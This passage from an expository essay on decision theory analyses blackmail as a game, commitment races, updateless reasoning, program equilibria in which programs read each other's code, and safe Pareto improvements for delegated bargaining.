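| She threatens everyone | −$1,000, +$1,000 | −$1,000,000, −$1,000,000 |

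Two combinations of policies are stable. If she threatens only payers, the target's best policy is to refuse, and she then has no reason to start threatening refusers. If she threatens everyone, the target's best policy is to pay, and she has no reason to become more selective. The target prefers the first combination and the threatener prefers the second. If each holds out for its preferred combination, they both lose $1,000,000.

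Threatening everyone gains her nothing from targets whose response is already fixed. Committed payers would have paid anyway, and committed refusers cost her $1,000,000 each. Her commitment is profitable only against targets who look at her policy first and adapt to it, paying if she threatens everyone and refusing if she is selective. If she faces only adaptable targets and committed refusers, she profits when the adaptable targets outnumber the refusers by more than 1,000 to 1. In counterfactual blackmail, where she stands to gain $100 million or lose $150 million, the threshold is only 1.5 to 1.

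The target's commitment to refuse likewise protects it from a threatener who considers the target's policy before deciding whether to threaten, but is ruinous against one who has already committed to ignoring that policy. Each side therefore wants the other to treat its policy as fixed when deciding what to do.

### Commitment races

Daniel Kokotajlo's 2019 essay *The Commitment Races Problem* describes the danger of rushing to make commitments. An agent that chooses by considering consequences can be bullied by anyone who has already made a commitment, since giving way is then the best response. Such an agent has a reason to make its own commitments before it learns about the other side's. If both sides hurry, they will commit after very little thought, and their commitments may clash.

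Kavka notes that Thomas Schelling, the economist who pioneered the study of threats, had already observed that a party to a conflict can gain by being irrational, having fewer options or lacking relevant information. Lacking information helps in a commitment race. A target that learns that its opponent threatens everyone will wish it had not found out, at least if the opponent would have predicted the target's ignorance and threatened more selectively.

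When the parties can predict each other, the winner is the one whose decision the other takes as settled when it reasons, and this need not be the one that acts first. For example, a threatener might plan to bind herself tomorrow, and a target that foresees this may give in today. If both parties are good at prediction, each can try to be the one whose decision is taken as settled, and there may be no fact about which of them decided first.

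Updatelessness alone may not solve this. An updateless target doesn't abandon its policy on learning that a threat has been made, but it still has to choose that policy using a prior, which must include assumptions about how the threatener chooses her own policy. Suppose the target thinks that only one threatener in 10,000 threatens everyone, and that the rest forecast perfectly and threaten only payers. The target expects to lose $100 on average by refusing and $1,000 by paying, so it adopts a policy of refusing, whatever it later learns.

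The threatener thinks that one target in 10,000 is a committed refuser, and that the others will look at her policy and adapt. Threatening everyone brings her an average of

0.9999 × $1,000 − 0.0001 × $1,000,000 = $899.90,

whereas being selective brings her nothing from these targets. She therefore adopts a policy of threatening everyone. When the two meet, they each lose $1,000,000. Each has followed the updateless rule correctly by its own prior, and neither will reconsider.

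Giving both sides the same prior would not be enough to settle which policies they choose. Both stable combinations are consistent with shared beliefs, since each policy is best if everyone expects the other side to adopt the matching one. Applying the updateless rule requires a probability for the opponent's policy, but the opponent is deriving that policy from a probability for one's own. Something else has to resolve this circularity, such as a convention, an obvious compromise, or one side's inability to adapt.

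Learning more before committing reduces the risk of a clash, because a party that sees the other's commitment in time can give way. But if a party is known to give way, others have more reason to make such commitments. An agent following pragmatic FDT would switch to CDT when someone tries to use the correspondence between predictor and agent for extortion. Switching avoids a mutual disaster, but the agent gives in to the extortion.

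### Programs that read each other

The race depends partly on each side having to commit without knowing what the other has committed to. Computer programs can remove that difficulty, because a program can take another program's code as input. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Moshe Tennenholtz studied games in which each player submits a program that can read all the other programs before it chooses an act.

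In a prisoner's dilemma, a player might submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other player's program would then defect. Each commitment is conditional on the other, so it doesn't matter who wrote theirs first.

This program is fragile, since an extra space in one copy is enough to prevent cooperation. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, by Mihaly Barasz and colleagues (2014), describes a program that searches for proofs instead of comparing texts. It cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, guarantees that two such programs will each find the proof rather than wait for each other forever, even if their code differs.

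Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) uses simulation instead. With a small probability, its program cooperates straight away, which prevents an endless chain of simulations. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would respond to it and copies that response. Two such programs always cooperate with each other, and one facing a program that always defects will almost always defect too.

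Readable programs would also make retaliation credible. An attacker who reads that a program will retaliate doesn't have to wonder whether it can sincerely intend to. The program also won't reconsider after the attack unless its code includes that step. Kavka's question about forming the intention then applies to the programmer, who chooses before the attack and can adopt the policy for the 17 units it saves.

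Blackmail is harder than the prisoner's dilemma because the parties want different outcomes. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and the programs only have to make cooperation safe. In mechanical blackmail, the threatener can guarantee herself zero by never starting her program, and the target can limit its loss to $1,000 by always paying. Conditional programs can stabilize any outcome in which each side does at least that well. These include the outcome with no threat and the one in which the target pays, so being able to read the programs does not determine which will happen.

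A target might submit a program that refuses any threatener who would spare refusers and pays one who would threaten everyone. This program avoids a $1,000,000 loss against spiteful opponents. But a selective threatener who learns that targets use it has good reason to submit a program that threatens everyone. To prevent this, the target would have to pay opponents who would have made the threat anyway and refuse those who adopted the policy to exploit the target's program. Both kinds of opponent could submit identical programs, and the target can't tell from the code why someone wrote it. If the target's program could also examine how the threatener chose her program, she would have a reason to commit at that earlier stage, and the race to commit would begin again there.

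Conditional programs may still be able to make a clash less destructive. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed one way in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A safe Pareto improvement changes how representatives play a game so that no one does worse than they would have in the original game, however the representatives would have played it.

In the blackmail case, both programs could contain a clause to publish a blank page instead of the incriminating material. Each program must act as if publishing the blank page would cost its own side $1,000,000. If the target's program didn't, the threat would lose its force and the threatener would not agree to the clause. If the threatener's program didn't, she could make threats for free and the target would not agree. Each program then pays, refuses or threatens exactly when it would have without the clause, so a target's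 program that would have paid the $1,000 still pays it. If the two sides' commitments clash, the threatener's program publishes a blank page and neither side loses anything.
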